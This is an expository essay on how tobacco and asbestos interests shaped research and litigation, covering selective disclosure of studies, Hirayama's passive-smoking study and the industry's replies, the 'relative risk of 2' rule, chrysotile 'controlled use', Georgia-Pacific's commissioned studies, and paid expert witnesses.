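The policy makers in all these simulations ignore the possibility that results have been withheld. Suppose one of them hears only from the propagandist, but knows that 20 scientists have each finished a ten-trial study and that he passes on every result in favour of A. He sends her five. If A were better, she would expect about ten. The 15 studies he withheld are worth about two units each in favour of B, or 30 in total, while the five he sent are worth about 15 in favour of A. Her odds on B should therefore rise about twentyfold, even though every study she has seen favours A.

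Economists had worked out a simple version of this reasoning by the early 1980s. In it, every seller holds a certificate grading its product from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and buyers can check a certificate but can't force a seller to show it. A seller with a 5 shows it, because otherwise buyers will assume something lower. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most a 4, so sellers with a 4 show theirs too. This continues down the scale until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their certificates. Economists call this "unraveling", and it implies that buyers should assume a silent seller has a 1.

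In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined when a decision maker can rely on verifiable information from people with a stake in the decision. They found that even one interested party may be enough to bring out everything relevant, but only if the decision maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter, and understands what that party wants. In the example above, the policy maker needed to know how many studies there were and how the propagandist chose among them. If she had known only that he had sent her five unfavourable studies, she could not have told how many were missing.

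Silence also isn't reliable evidence of bad results when the silent party may have nothing to report. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits Ronald Dye's 1985 work with showing that if some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, sellers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for sellers who don't know. The tobacco companies' silence was ambiguous in this way. A sceptic in 1959 might have noticed that the TIRC had published no studies of tobacco smoke and concluded that it was hiding bad results. In fact the committee had done no such studies, although R. J. Reynolds did have unpublished data on carcinogens.

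*Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about secret research. In its model, the sender investigates privately and has only a limited ability to misreport what she finds. The listener responds with as much scepticism as possible and ends up learning everything the sender discovered. This result holds in equilibrium, when each side correctly anticipates how the other will behave. The policy makers in Weatherall and colleagues' model don't anticipate the propagandist's behaviour at all, so the two models cover opposite extremes of suspicion.

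Experiments suggest that many people are closer to the unsuspecting extreme. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had some participants decide whether to disclose information to others, who then acted on what they were told. The senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Participants in a laboratory can get feedback within minutes, but a smoker in 1954 who was not suspicious enough of a company's silence might have waited 25 years for feedback and would have received it only once.

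Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between informants with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for sophistication and prior knowledge, although competition alone is not generally enough. For example, a health charity can answer selective sharing by citing the studies that a company left out, which anyone can find in a library. This doesn't work against biased production when the company holds the only copies of the omitted studies.

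### What the model can show about tobacco

Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone can't establish that propaganda misled people about smoking, but they think their model is realistic enough to describe a process that could really happen. They also think that, together with Oreskes and Conway's archival work, it gives strong reasons to believe that the companies' strategy was an important cause of the long delay in regulation and in the shift in public attitudes. Researchers can rerun a simulation without the propagandist, which they can't do with the events of the 1950s. But how much difference this makes in the simulation depends on assumptions about how people listen, the most important being that policy makers don't suspect the evidence has been selected. Weatherall and colleagues suggest studying listeners who allow for selective evidence, and warn that some sensible-looking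 rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

The evidence on lung cancer also fits the model's hard cases poorly. If the 29 case-control studies behind the Surgeon General's report had given misleading results as often as the studies in the worked example, seven or eight would have pointed the other way, but only one failed to find a link. When an association is that strong, a selective sharer has few contrary results to share. Selective sharing was better suited to heart disease, where the relative risk was much smaller, and to asbestos, where the early studies were small and few.

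According to Weatherall and colleagues, the TIRC also supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose research convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. This true result helped the cigarette companies because it drew attention to another cause of the disease. The model leaves out this kind of evidence, since its propagandist shares only studies that happen to give the wrong answer to the question in dispute. Hueper's work was misleading only if readers took one cause of lung cancer as a reason to doubt another.

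## Study design and demands for more proof

Cigarette companies could dispute the evidence on second-hand smoke more easily than the evidence on smoking itself. A non-smoker who lives with a smoker breathes far less smoke than the smoker does, so the extra risk is small and hard to measure. Researchers must decide how to measure exposure, whom to compare, how long to follow people and how much proof to require. A defensible choice on any of these can hide a real effect.

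### Hirayama's study of non-smoking wives

For 14 years Takeshi Hirayama followed 91,540 married women in Japan who said they did not smoke, and grouped them by their husbands' smoking. He reported the results in January 1981 in *Non-smoking wives of heavy smokers have a higher risk of lung cancer*.

| Husband's smoking | Wives' lung cancer deaths | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
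| None or occasional | 32 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Former smoker, or 1–19 cigarettes a day | 86 | 14.0 | 1.61 |
| 20 or more cigarettes a day | 56 | 18.1 | 2.08 |

The risk rose with the husband's smoking in both farming and other families, while his drinking made no significant difference. But Hirayama put the relative risk at about 1.8 for passive smoking and only 3.8 for women who smoked themselves. Passive smokers therefore had more than a quarter of the smokers' extra risk, despite breathing much less smoke. This gave careful readers reason to doubt the size of the effect, if not its existence.

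*Hirayama's work has stood the test of time* (Ong and Glantz, 2000) reports that the industry commissioned a critique from the statistician Nathan Mantel and used it in advertisements that reached an estimated 80 per cent of Americans. Mantel objected to how Hirayama had combined his figures, but recalculation from more detailed tables later confirmed Hirayama's result. The advertisements also cited an American study by Lawrence Garfinkel, which had found little or no extra risk. Like Hirayama, Garfinkel had measured exposure by the husband's smoking, so the study the companies cited shared a main weakness of the one they were attacking.

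An internal Brown & Williamson memo from July 1981 reported that industry scientists believed Hirayama "is a good scientist" and that his paper was correct. It also reported a claim that the Tobacco Institute knew this when it criticised him. Company lawyers handled the memo, so it gives the scientists' opinions second-hand, but the lawyers had no obvious reason to invent them.

The publicity partly backfired. Other epidemiologists tried to find out who was right, and by 1986 there were 13 studies of passive smoking and lung cancer. That year, the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes the disease.

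### Secret smokers

The industry had a better objection than Mantel's. Critics suspected that many Japanese women hid their smoking. Because smokers tend to marry each other, these women would be more common among the smokers' wives and would raise that group's cancer rate.

Hirayama's figures allow a rough check of the objection that some of the wives smoked secretly. Suppose that a husband's smoke is harmless, that secret smokers have the same 3.8-fold risk as other women who smoke, and that none of the non-smokers' wives smoked secretly. Then 39 per cent (1.08 divided by 2.8) of the heavy smokers' wives would have had to be secret smokers to produce the relative risk of 2.08. A relative risk of 1.2, which is closer to what later studies found, would require only 7 per cent. The objection is therefore weak against Hirayama's highest figure but serious against a small risk.

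In 1991 Christopher Proctor, a scientist then working for the law firm Covington & Burling, invited Eiji Yano of Teikyo University in Tokyo to lead a study of the problem. Six tobacco companies agreed to pay. Hong and Bero found from internal papers, in *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (2002), that Philip Morris wanted Proctor to be a "behind-the-scenes" director whose name would not appear on any publication. A Philip Morris scientist predicted that the data would probably contradict Hirayama's defenders.

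Interviewers questioned about 400 wives in two cities and collected urine samples. An R. J. Reynolds laboratory tested the samples for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. Of the 318 women who said they did not smoke, 28 (8.8 per cent) had levels typical of smokers. But 8 of the 78 women who said they smoked had levels typical of non-smokers, and Yano could not see why a woman would pretend to smoke. He also had 100 non-smoking women wear nicotine monitors for a week. The readings agreed with what the women had said about their exposure, but not with the urine tests.

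Yano told Proctor in July 1993 that they had "somewhat fundamental issues" to discuss before the paper went further. Later that month Proctor asked the companies to let Peter Lee, an industry consultant, submit it instead. Lee published it in 1995 as sole author and concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis". He acknowledged Yano's contribution and the tobacco funding, but did not disclose that Yano, the principal investigator, had objected to the analysis. In *Japanese spousal smoking study revisited* (2005), Yano says he did not know the paper had been published until he read Hong and Bero's article.

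Yano's case against the urine test isn't conclusive. A light smoker who had not smoked for a few days could test as a non-smoker, and the women with monitors all described themselves as non-smokers, so their results can't show how well the test picks out smokers. Lee's omission of a result that favoured Hirayama is more damaging. The study's other purpose was to learn whether smokers' families had less healthy habits, which might explain the wives' cancers. Yano compared 54 items of diet and lifestyle and found significant differences in three, about as many as chance would produce.

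### Measuring exposure at work and at home

Philip Morris, Reynolds and Lorillard founded the Center for Indoor Air Research (CIAR) in 1988. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* describes two kinds of CIAR grant. Outside scientists reviewed projects worth $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993, and 70 per cent of these projects dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives reviewed another $4 million of projects. Almost two-thirds of those concerned second-hand smoke, but most of the executives' projects measured exposure rather than health effects. Low readings could support the claim that people breathed too little smoke to be harmed, and even high readings would not show that anyone had fallen ill.

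The tobacco industry's 16 Cities Study, which Reynolds originated, compared smoke in workplaces with smoke in homes. Its researchers pooled workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that did not, and concluded that people breathed less smoke at work. From 1996 the companies used this conclusion to argue against workplace smoking restrictions (Barnes, Hammond and Glantz, 2006, *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*).

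If half of all offices ban smoking and have no smoke, while the other half have 10 units, the average is 5. Yet nobody in an office that allows smoking breathes less smoke than before. As more employers ban smoking, the average falls and a law seems less necessary, although workers in the remaining offices still need it. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007) replied to the study's lead researcher in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*. They calculated from his data that smoke-free workplaces would halve the total exposure of people who lived with smokers and almost eliminate it for most others.

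### Enstrom and Kabat

James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat published a much larger study, partly funded by CIAR, in the *British Medical Journal* in 2003. It used data that the American Cancer Society had begun collecting in 1959 and followed 35,561 Californians who had never smoked and whose spouses' smoking habits were on record. Among the women, those married to smokers died of lung cancer at 0.99 times the rate of those married to non-smokers, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.37. Enstrom and Kabat concluded that the results did not support a causal link but did not rule out a small effect.

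The second half of that conclusion matters because the dispute was about a small effect. An interval that reaches 1.37 is compatible with a relative risk of 1.2 or with no added risk. The long follow-up provided more deaths to analyse but made the exposure data worse. The researchers counted deaths up to 1998, but for most people they had recorded the spouse's smoking no later than 1972. By 1998 some husbands had given up smoking or died. Women married to non-smokers had also breathed plenty of smoke in the offices and restaurants of the 1960s. Both problems make the two groups' exposure more alike and push the estimated relative risk towards 1.

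Kabat recalls in Quillette's *Dogmatism, Data, and Public Health* (2023) that he and his colleagues stressed in 1985 that researchers should record lifetime exposure in different settings. The 1959 survey had not done this, and later analysis could not fully make up for the missing data. Enstrom and Kabat questioned some survivors in 1999 and thought their answers broadly supported the original grouping.

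McKee's *Background must be examined* called for a review of how the paper came about. Phillips's *Warning* (2007) defended Enstrom's work as legitimate science and accused influential anti-tobacco activists of harming researchers who disagreed with them. The tobacco money justified a closer look, but the exposure data would be just as weak if a charity had paid for the whole study.

### The European study and the rule of two

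In 1988 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, began a large European study of lung cancer in non-smokers. Philip Morris feared that the results would lead to new restrictions. According to The Independent's *Tobacco firms sabotaged passive smoking study*, one aim listed in a 1993 company memo was to "delay the progress and/or release" of the study.

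Before IARC's researchers published their study in 1998, a British newspaper reported that it had found no link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. IARC and the World Health Organization called the report "false and misleading". The study found a 16 per cent higher risk of lung cancer among people married to smokers and a 17 per cent higher risk among people exposed at work. Neither increase was statistically significant, so the study alone could not exclude chance, but the estimates fitted the earlier evidence well. In 1997 Allan Hackshaw and two colleagues had pooled 37 studies and found a 24 per cent higher risk among non-smokers who lived with smokers. Correcting for smokers who said they didn't smoke, for diet and for the smoke that the comparison group breathed elsewhere changed this to 26 per cent.

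Philip Morris also tried to change the standard officials would use to judge such results. It adopted a code of "good epidemiology practices" that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had first drafted, and from 1994 to 2000 it had links to seemingly independent seminars on the subject in America, Europe and China (UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research* (2001)). Under Philip Morris's version, policy makers would disregard any relative risk below 2. *The Science for Profit Model* gives the relative risks from second-hand smoke as about 1.2 for lung cancer and 1.3 for heart disease, so policy makers would have automatically disregarded both. Ong and Glantz (2001) made the same criticism in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*.

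The rule started from a reasonable concern that small relative risks are hard to separate from confounding, which occurs when something else that differs between the groups, such as diet, causes the disease. In the 1990s several prominent epidemiologists said they distrusted a single study with a relative risk below 2 or 3. That is a good reason to ask for more studies with different weaknesses, and epidemiologists had supplied them by then.

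A relative risk of 2 also matters in compensation claims, because half the cases among exposed people would then have happened anyway, and the exposure is as likely as not to have caused any one person's illness. At 1.2, it accounts for only one case in six. A court might refuse to compensate a single patient on that basis, but a regulator has to consider how many deaths to prevent across the population. With tens of millions of people exposed, American officials put the toll at about 3,000 lung cancer deaths a year. Under the rule, even smoking itself would not have counted as a cause of coronary disease, for which the Surgeon General's committee had found a relative risk of 1.7.

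The campaign failed in Europe, where the EU had adopted no such resolution by late 2000. Philip Morris had more success in the United States, where it lobbied behind the scenes for a 1998 law that let outsiders request data from federally funded studies. Bero points out that the law did not cover industry-funded research, so a company could demand a university's data and keep its own private.

### Chrysotile and "controlled use"

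By the 1980s asbestos producers could no longer deny that asbestos killed people, and Canadian firms defended chrysotile on narrower grounds. The Asbestos Institute in Montreal, which the industry and the Canadian and Quebec governments funded, promoted "controlled use". It argued that chrysotile was much less dangerous than the amphiboles and that workers could handle it safely if employers kept dust levels low. Support for this view came from McDonald's studies of Quebec miners and from experiments on how quickly the lungs clear the fibres.

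David Bernstein, a toxicologist in Geneva, carried out many of these experiments in the 2000s with money from asbestos producers. Georgia-Pacific, which had sold products containing chrysotile, later paid for similar work. In a typical experiment, rats breathed asbestos dust for six hours a day over five days, and researchers counted the fibres left in their lungs at intervals over the following year. They concentrated on fibres longer than 20 micrometres, which the lung's scavenger cells are too small to swallow. Half of the long Canadian chrysotile fibres were gone after about 11 days, compared with more than a year for amosite and crocidolite.

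These results fit what pathologists found in the lungs of dead Quebec miners, which often contained more tremolite than chrysotile, although the dust had contained only a trace of tremolite. Faster clearance of chrysotile would also help explain why it is much less likely than the amphiboles to cause mesothelioma, a point on which the industry was largely right.

But a rat that breathes dust for five days resembles a worker who leaves the job after a week. A worker who stays keeps inhaling new fibres while the old ones dissolve. If half the fibres disappear every 11 days, the amount in the lungs levels off at about 16 days' intake and stays there while exposure continues. The experiment also measured how long fibres stayed in the lung, not whether the animals got cancer. In 1974 Wagner and colleagues reported that rats exposed to chrysotile for long periods developed about as many lung tumours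 as rats exposed to amphiboles, even though much less chrysotile remained in their lungs. Bernstein and others objected that the doses in such experiments were unrealistically high. That criticism is fair, but a short clearance test still does not measure whether fibres cause cancer.

IARC's 2012 review concluded that every form of asbestos, including chrysotile, causes mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, though it acknowledged debate over how much the fibres differ in potency. IARC classifies substances by whether they can cause cancer, not by how much cancer a given dose will cause, so this verdict does not refute controlled use, although people often cite it as if it did. A 1998 World Health Organization review is more relevant because it found no level of chrysotile exposure below which the cancer risk disappeared, so "safe" can only mean that the remaining risk is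 small enough to accept.

Controlled use also assumes that someone is managing exposure to the dust. A factory can install fans and measure its dust, but an electrician who drills into an old cement board may not know that it contains asbestos. Canada challenged France's asbestos ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001, partly because the judges did not accept that controlled use would protect people such as builders and homeowners as well as a ban would. Canada banned most uses of asbestos in 2018.

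### The American ban

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court struck down most of that rule in 1991. The court said the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. Congress removed that requirement in 2016, and in March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos.

The rule immediately banned imports of chrysotile for the chlorine industry, which used it in filters, but gave plants already using it at least five years to convert, and in some cases up to twelve. It allowed six months for vehicle brakes and several other products, and two years for most sheet gaskets. It does not require anyone to remove asbestos from existing buildings.

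Chemical industry groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that had overturned the first ban. In June 2025 the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, which it expected to take about 30 months. In July the agency dropped that plan, and the lawsuit resumed with the rule still in force.

The legal fight depends partly on which workers' data should be used to estimate the risk. The EPA based its estimate on chrysotile textile workers in North and South Carolina, whose lung cancer risk rose much more steeply with exposure than that of the Quebec miners. An industry lawyer can fairly question whether the textile figures apply to someone who fits gaskets, and the EPA can fairly raise the same objection to the miners' figures.

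### Asking the critic to commit

Honest critics and companies trying to delay action can raise the same objection. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whether the critic has said in advance what evidence would settle the matter, and whether they apply the same standard to studies whose results they welcome.

Lee partly met the first condition. In 1991 he wrote that finding many secret smokers among Japanese women should change how people interpreted the link between a husband's smoking and his wife's lung cancer. By the same reasoning, evidence that the women had reported their smoking reliably should have strengthened Hirayama's case. When Yano reported that their answers were reliable, the companies replaced him as author. The advertisements against Hirayama fail the second condition because they used Garfinkel's study without applying the same doubts to it.

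Chrysotile's defenders blamed the Quebec mesotheliomas on tremolite, an explanation that can be tested by looking for the disease where the chrysotile contains no tremolite. At Balangero in northern Italy, researchers found no tremolite in the mine's chrysotile, yet several miners developed mesothelioma. Some writers then suggested that balangeroite, another fibrous mineral in the rock, might be responsible. They could be right, but unless they also say which mine would provide evidence against their view, no result can refute it.

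Regulators also sometimes choose a standard of proof after seeing much of the evidence. In its 1992 report on second-hand smoke, the EPA used a 90 per cent confidence interval instead of the usual 95, which made it easier to call the result significant. It argued that it needed to test only for harm because nobody expected smoke to protect people from cancer. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if the EPA had adopted the standard before seeing most of the data. Bero says that some of the industry's other criticisms of the draft were valid and improved the final report, although the volume of comments probably delayed it.

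A Philip Morris memo of April 1998 shows why a company might not want to commit itself to an epidemiology code. SourceWatch, a wiki hostile to the industry, reproduces the text on its page *GEP (SGDoc 1998)*. Ted Sanders, a company scientist, wrote that the corporate affairs department had at first expected the code to dismiss relative risks below 2, but that no epidemiological organisation would agree to this. He had opposed the project. He thought epidemiologists did not yet understand all their sources of error, and that once a code was "cast in concrete" it would be harder to argue that a study's results might not be meaningful.

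## Paid experts and research made for the courtroom

A company can delay a regulation by repeatedly asking for more studies, but in a lawsuit it needs its evidence by the day of the trial. In an American lawsuit over a disease, the injured person usually has to show that the product can cause the disease, that he was exposed to enough of it, and that it more likely than not caused his illness. Jurors need help to judge these questions, so both sides hire experts, who need studies to cite.

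Sometimes the study a company needs for its defence doesn't exist. By 2005, few university scientists had any reason to measure the dust from an asbestos wall filler that had been off the market for nearly 30 years, but a manufacturer facing thousands of claims did. A published paper is also more useful to the manufacturer than a report written for one trial. American judges often decide whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear, and publication in a peer-reviewed journal counts in its favour. Once the paper is published, other experts can cite it in later cases as part of the scientific literature, and the opposing lawyers must pay someone to answer it.

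### Georgia-Pacific's joint compound

The filler was joint compound, a putty that builders spread over gaps between drywall sheets and sand smooth when dry. Georgia-Pacific, an Atlanta building products company, sold versions containing 2 to 7 per cent chrysotile until 1977. Selikoff's group reported in the 1970s that sanding, sweeping or mixing joint compound could raise up to 12 times as much asbestos dust as federal law allowed. By the spring of 2005 Georgia-Pacific faced more than 60,000 claims and nearly $1 billion in liability, according to court records obtained by the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit news organisation.

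That April the company hired John Childs to design its defence against the asbestos lawsuits. In August he wrote to Stewart Holm, the company's director of toxicology, confirming that Holm would also work as a consultant on the litigation. In that role Holm would answer only to the company's lawyers and mark his notes and reports as privileged. He had never worked on asbestos. The programme he planned paid 18 scientists a total of $6 million, nearly all of it through three contracts.

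| Contractor | Payment | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, a consulting firm | $3.3 million | Checking the dust measurements of the 1970s |
| Environ, a consulting firm | $1.5 million | Modelling how much dust workers had breathed |
| David Bernstein, toxicologist | About $850,000 | Rat experiments |

Holm could not find enough of the old compound to test, so the researchers made new batches containing asbestos. They spread the compound on wallboard, sanded it and sent the dust to a laboratory near Geneva. This was sensible, but readers had to trust that the new batches behaved like the original.

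In a pilot study on his usual five-day schedule, Bernstein's team divided rats into three groups of 14, which breathed clean air, chrysotile, or chrysotile mixed with joint compound. The lungs of the rats that breathed chrysotile looked like those of the rats that breathed clean air. Holm later conceded under oath that a two-year inhalation study is the preferred way to test whether a fibre causes cancer, but on his lawyer's advice he would not say why the company had not done one. A government panel that included Bernstein had endorsed such studies in the 1990s. In earlier, longer tests of man-made fibres, Bernstein and other researchers had used chrysotile as the substance they expected to cause harm, and it had given rats lung tumours and mesothelioma.

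Exponent's scientists prepared air samples by an older and a newer method, and found significantly higher fibre counts with the older one. It was fair to ask whether Selikoff's group had overestimated the dust, and this result suggested that it had. Fred Boelter of Environ told the Center for Public Integrity that his firm had filled a gap in the literature and that he did not care which side he worked for.

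### The disclosures

The scientists published 13 articles from 2008 onward. Bernstein's first paper described the work as "sponsored by a grant" from Georgia-Pacific, but the company was paying him by the hour, at first 350 Swiss francs and later 400. That paper and the next three did not mention that he had testified for the company in 2007.

The programme came to light because Holm's name appeared on the first paper as a co-author. Jerry Kristal, a lawyer for injured workers, noticed it and questioned Holm under oath for three days in June 2011. That October, Holm sent the journal *Inhalation Toxicology* a clarification stating that the company had commissioned the studies in response to lawsuits, and the journal's publisher apologised. The clarification still did not mention that a company lawyer had commented on manuscripts before publication.

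Georgia-Pacific said in court that it had disclosed its role and submitted the studies to reviewers it had not chosen. But peer reviewers see only the manuscript, so they could not have known what the lawyer had suggested, and they seldom check raw data. Noah Seixas, the editor of another journal that had published two of the papers, wrote that the revelations did not prove the data fraudulent or the conclusions unjustified, though he thought they challenged the principle of open inquiry.

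### The 2013 ruling on privilege

Kristal wanted Georgia-Pacific's records, but the company claimed two legal protections for them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential exchanges in which a client seeks legal advice, but not exchanges that furthered a fraud. A separate rule protects material that a party prepares for a lawsuit. In New York, opponents can obtain most such material if they have a substantial need for it and can't get the equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship.

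In June 2013 a unanimous appeals court upheld two orders in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig*, in an opinion by Justice Andrias (2013). The first required a judge to read the company's internal communications in private and decide whether the fraud exception to privilege applied. To obtain this review, the plaintiffs needed only a factual basis for a good-faith belief that the communications might reveal evidence of fraud. To remove the privilege, they would have to show probable cause to believe that a fraud had occurred and that the communications had furthered it.

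Andrias reviewed eight of the studies and noted that two falsely stated that Georgia-Pacific did not take part in designing the study, analysing the data or preparing the manuscript. None of the eight disclosed the lawyer's review. He held that the communications "could have been in furtherance of a fraud", but did not find that they were. The Center for Public Integrity overstated this ruling when it reported that the court had found reason to believe the company had perpetrated a fraudulent scheme.

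The second order required Georgia-Pacific to give the plaintiffs the data behind the published studies, including microscope images and calculations. The company had said it planned to use the results in court, and Andrias ruled that it could not rely on its experts' conclusions while claiming privilege over the data. For the time being, it could still withhold its lawyers' and consultants' notes, comments and opinions.

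The official who handled document disputes for the trial court had taken a broader view in 2011. According to a decision of the New York State courts, she thought material intended for publication was not privileged, but after reading the company's correspondence with its outside consultants, she ruled that it was privileged. *A Cautionary Tale on How Not to Sponsor a Scientific Study* (Schachtman, 2013) treated the case as a warning to companies that pay for research to use in lawsuits.

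### The car makers and brake mechanics

Ford had been losing lawsuits by mechanics with mesothelioma who blamed the asbestos in brake linings. In 2001 one of its lawyers called Dennis Paustenbach, a toxicologist and then a vice president at Exponent. Paustenbach later testified that asbestos had not interested him much before then. The Center for Public Integrity, citing sworn depositions, reported that over the next 15 years Ford paid $18.2 million to Exponent and $21 million to ChemRisk, a firm Paustenbach restarted in 2003, for journal articles and expert testimony. An earlier article by the Center put the total for Ford, General Motors and Chrysler at nearly $43 million since 2001. The two sums overlap, and neither separates the cost of research from that of testimony.

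In 2004 Exponent scientists published a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) funded by the three car makers. They concluded that working as a motor mechanic does not increase the risk of mesothelioma, and a 2015 update reached the same conclusion. Paustenbach argued that nearly 20 studies had found no increased risk, and that they would not all agree unless they were right.

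His critics replied that the studies had counted the wrong people. Kay Teschke, a co-author of one of them, testified that some mechanics work only on engines or wheel alignment, and that including them dilutes the exposure. Suppose that regular brake work triples a man's risk, but only one mechanic in ten does it. The relative risk for all mechanics would then be 1.2, which is very hard to detect when the disease is so rare. Pooling 20 such studies reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct the dilution they share. A Danish researcher did find an excess, one mesothelioma among mechanics where she would have expected none, but she said the number was too small to settle the matter.

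Dilution could have caused the studies to miss a risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk exists. Ford also had a plausible reason to doubt the risk. In 1968 a hygienist at its British company reported that the linings were 40 to 60 per cent asbestos, but that the dust in brake drums contained little because repeated braking decomposed most of it. He wanted doctors to examine some experienced mechanics to confirm that the dust was safe. More than 100 doctors and scientists have since signed legal briefs stating that asbestos in brakes can cause mesothelioma. That could be true even if the average mechanic's risk is too small to measure, so the briefs and the meta-analysis partly address different questions.

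Craig Biegel, a retired lawyer who had represented companies and later plaintiffs, searched a medical database for papers on asbestos and brakes published between 1998 and 2015.

| Authors | Papers | Papers reporting a link with disease or high exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Experts known to work for industry | 27 | 0 |
| Plaintiffs' experts | 10 | 10 |
| Foreign scientists with no known role in lawsuits | 11 | 10 |

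The foreign scientists agreed with the plaintiffs' experts much more often than with the industry's, which suggests that the industry papers are less representative. But Biegel sorted the papers himself, and a high dust reading doesn't show that anyone fell ill. His figures also show that a reader who simply counted papers would find that most supported the industry's view.

In 2009 the National Cancer Institute published a fact sheet that said there was no evidence linking brake work to mesothelioma, citing a 2004 meta-analysis. Arthur Frank, a professor at Drexel University, complained. Within two weeks the institute dropped the citation and wrote instead that the overall evidence suggested no safe level of asbestos exposure.

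Paustenbach told a Ford lawyer in 2010 that his firm's papers had "changed the scientific playing field in the courtroom", and that this had led to fewer verdicts for plaintiffs and smaller settlements. He was asking for higher fees, so he had reason to exaggerate. Ford won some asbestos cases, but it lost one in Tennessee in 2015 despite testimony from two Exponent scientists. The jury awarded $4.65 million to a mechanic's wife with mesothelioma and held Ford 71 per cent responsible.

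### Historians for the cigarette companies

In court, what a company knew and when it knew it can matter as much as the harm its product caused. Paustenbach and his colleagues published a history of what was known about asbestos in brakes. Egilman (2011) called it misleading because it did not properly address what the manufacturers should have known. Cigarette companies hired professional historians. In 1984 their law firms formed a committee to look for non-medical defences, and the committee sought experts on what the public had known about smoking.

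*Everyone knew but no one had proof* (Proctor, 2006) examined historians' testimony for tobacco companies in American courts from 1990 to 2002. The historians told juries that smokers had always known the risks and had only themselves to blame. They also argued that doctors still had honest doubts long after the 1950s, so the companies had acted responsibly in saying there was no proof.

The two claims can both be true, since people can believe something before scientists prove it. But together they require evidence strong enough that a smoker should have acted on it, yet weak enough that a cigarette company could reasonably deny it. The company knew everything the smoker could have read and also had its own chemists' reports. Companies also had to tell juries that hardly anyone had doubted smoking was harmful, although they had spent decades encouraging people to doubt it.

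In one Canadian trial, history students who collected press clippings for two of the industry's experts also gathered tobacco advertisements by accident. Smokers who read the warnings in those newspapers would have seen the advertisements too.

Proctor testifies for the other side, so he has an interest in discrediting these witnesses, but some of their mistakes are easy to check. According to an article on the History News Network, Peter English told a court that toxicologists first found benzpyrene, a carcinogen, in tobacco smoke in 1954. Another scientist had identified it in the 1930s. The companies' historians nearly always testified on subjects they had not published on, according to the same article.

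### Doctors for the cigarette companies

In Florida, a 2006 court decision allowed about 8,000 smokers and families to sue without proving again that cigarettes are dangerous and addictive. The main question in their trials was whether smoking had caused a particular person's disease. *Testimony by Otolaryngologists in Defense of Tobacco Companies 2009–2014* (Jackler, 2015) examined nine of these cases, in which six ear, nose and throat specialists testified for cigarette makers. Five of the six consistently said that smoking had not caused the cancer.

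The paid experts offered long lists of other possible causes of cancer, including mouthwash, salted fish, petrol fumes and city life. One doctor attributed a heavy smoker's throat cancer mainly to heredity because his mother and sisters had had breast or uterine cancer and two brothers had had prostate or bladder cancer. Another, who had testified for the tobacco industry for about 20 years, admitted that he had never identified smoking as the cause in the cases he worked on. A third said that a law firm had written her opinion and she had approved it.

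The legal standard in these cases was whether smoking more likely than not caused the cancer. Jackler cites an odds ratio of 19 for cancer of the larynx in people who smoke more than 20 cigarettes a day, which implies that smoking accounts for about 18 of every 19 cases among them. Some plaintiffs had quit years earlier. The risk is still three to four times a non-smoker's 15 years after quitting, so smoking would account for at least two-thirds of cases even then, but several doctors testified that the risk disappears after ten years. The defence had a better argument about cancers with a weaker link to smoking, such as the mouth cancer of a woman who may have stopped 20 years before.

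Jackler studied only witnesses for the cigarette companies, so his study can't show whether the plaintiffs' doctors were any more careful. Schachtman Law objected that the study attacked the witnesses' ethics and motives. One of the six doctors said in the Minnesota Daily's *U doctor allegedly misled jury Florida cancer case* that Jackler had mischaracterised his role. Jackler agreed that this doctor had not explicitly denied that smoking caused the cancer.

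### X-ray readers for the plaintiffs

Lawyers for asbestos claimants also had favourite experts. Many relied on B readers, doctors who have passed a federal examination in classifying X-rays for dust disease. In 2004 Joseph Gitlin of Johns Hopkins and his colleagues gave independent radiologists 551 chest X-rays that plaintiffs' lawyers had used to support claims. The lawyers' readers had found changes consistent with asbestos in nearly all of them, but the independent radiologists found them in less than 5 per cent (AuntMinnie's *Study sounds alarm over integrity of expert readers' testimony*).

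The near-perfect score is unsurprising, because lawyers don't sue over films that look normal. The low rate of agreement is harder to explain, because doctors reading such films usually disagree only about a third of the time. Selection could account for some of it. Suppose lawyers screen 1,000 people, five of whom have visible scarring. Their reader spots all five but also sees scarring in 10 per cent of the others. He will report about 105 cases, and an accurate second reader will confirm only about 5 per cent of them. The first reader could be honest, but the lawyers would still be suing mostly for people without visible disease.

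Lawyers could also find readers who see scarring more often than most. In a US Navy screening programme, the share of films in which individual B readers reported dust disease ranged from about 2 to 32 per cent. Hiring those at the upper end would be a form of industrial selection. The federal examination would not prevent this, because the B reader programme does not monitor how readers perform in everyday work (Attfield and Petsonk, 2004).

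Gitlin's study had the same kind of sponsorship as the defence research described above. AuntMinnie's *Part I* reports that a lawyer who defended asbestos companies helped to start it. PropertyCasualty360's *Asbestos Expert Testimony Doubted* (2004) adds that the money came mostly from defence lawyers, that Gitlin had been a consultant for them, and that the Johns Hopkins researchers were not allowed to draw conclusions. But the study found a very large gap between readings, and a 1990 study of tyre workers had also found a significant discrepancy between first and second readings.

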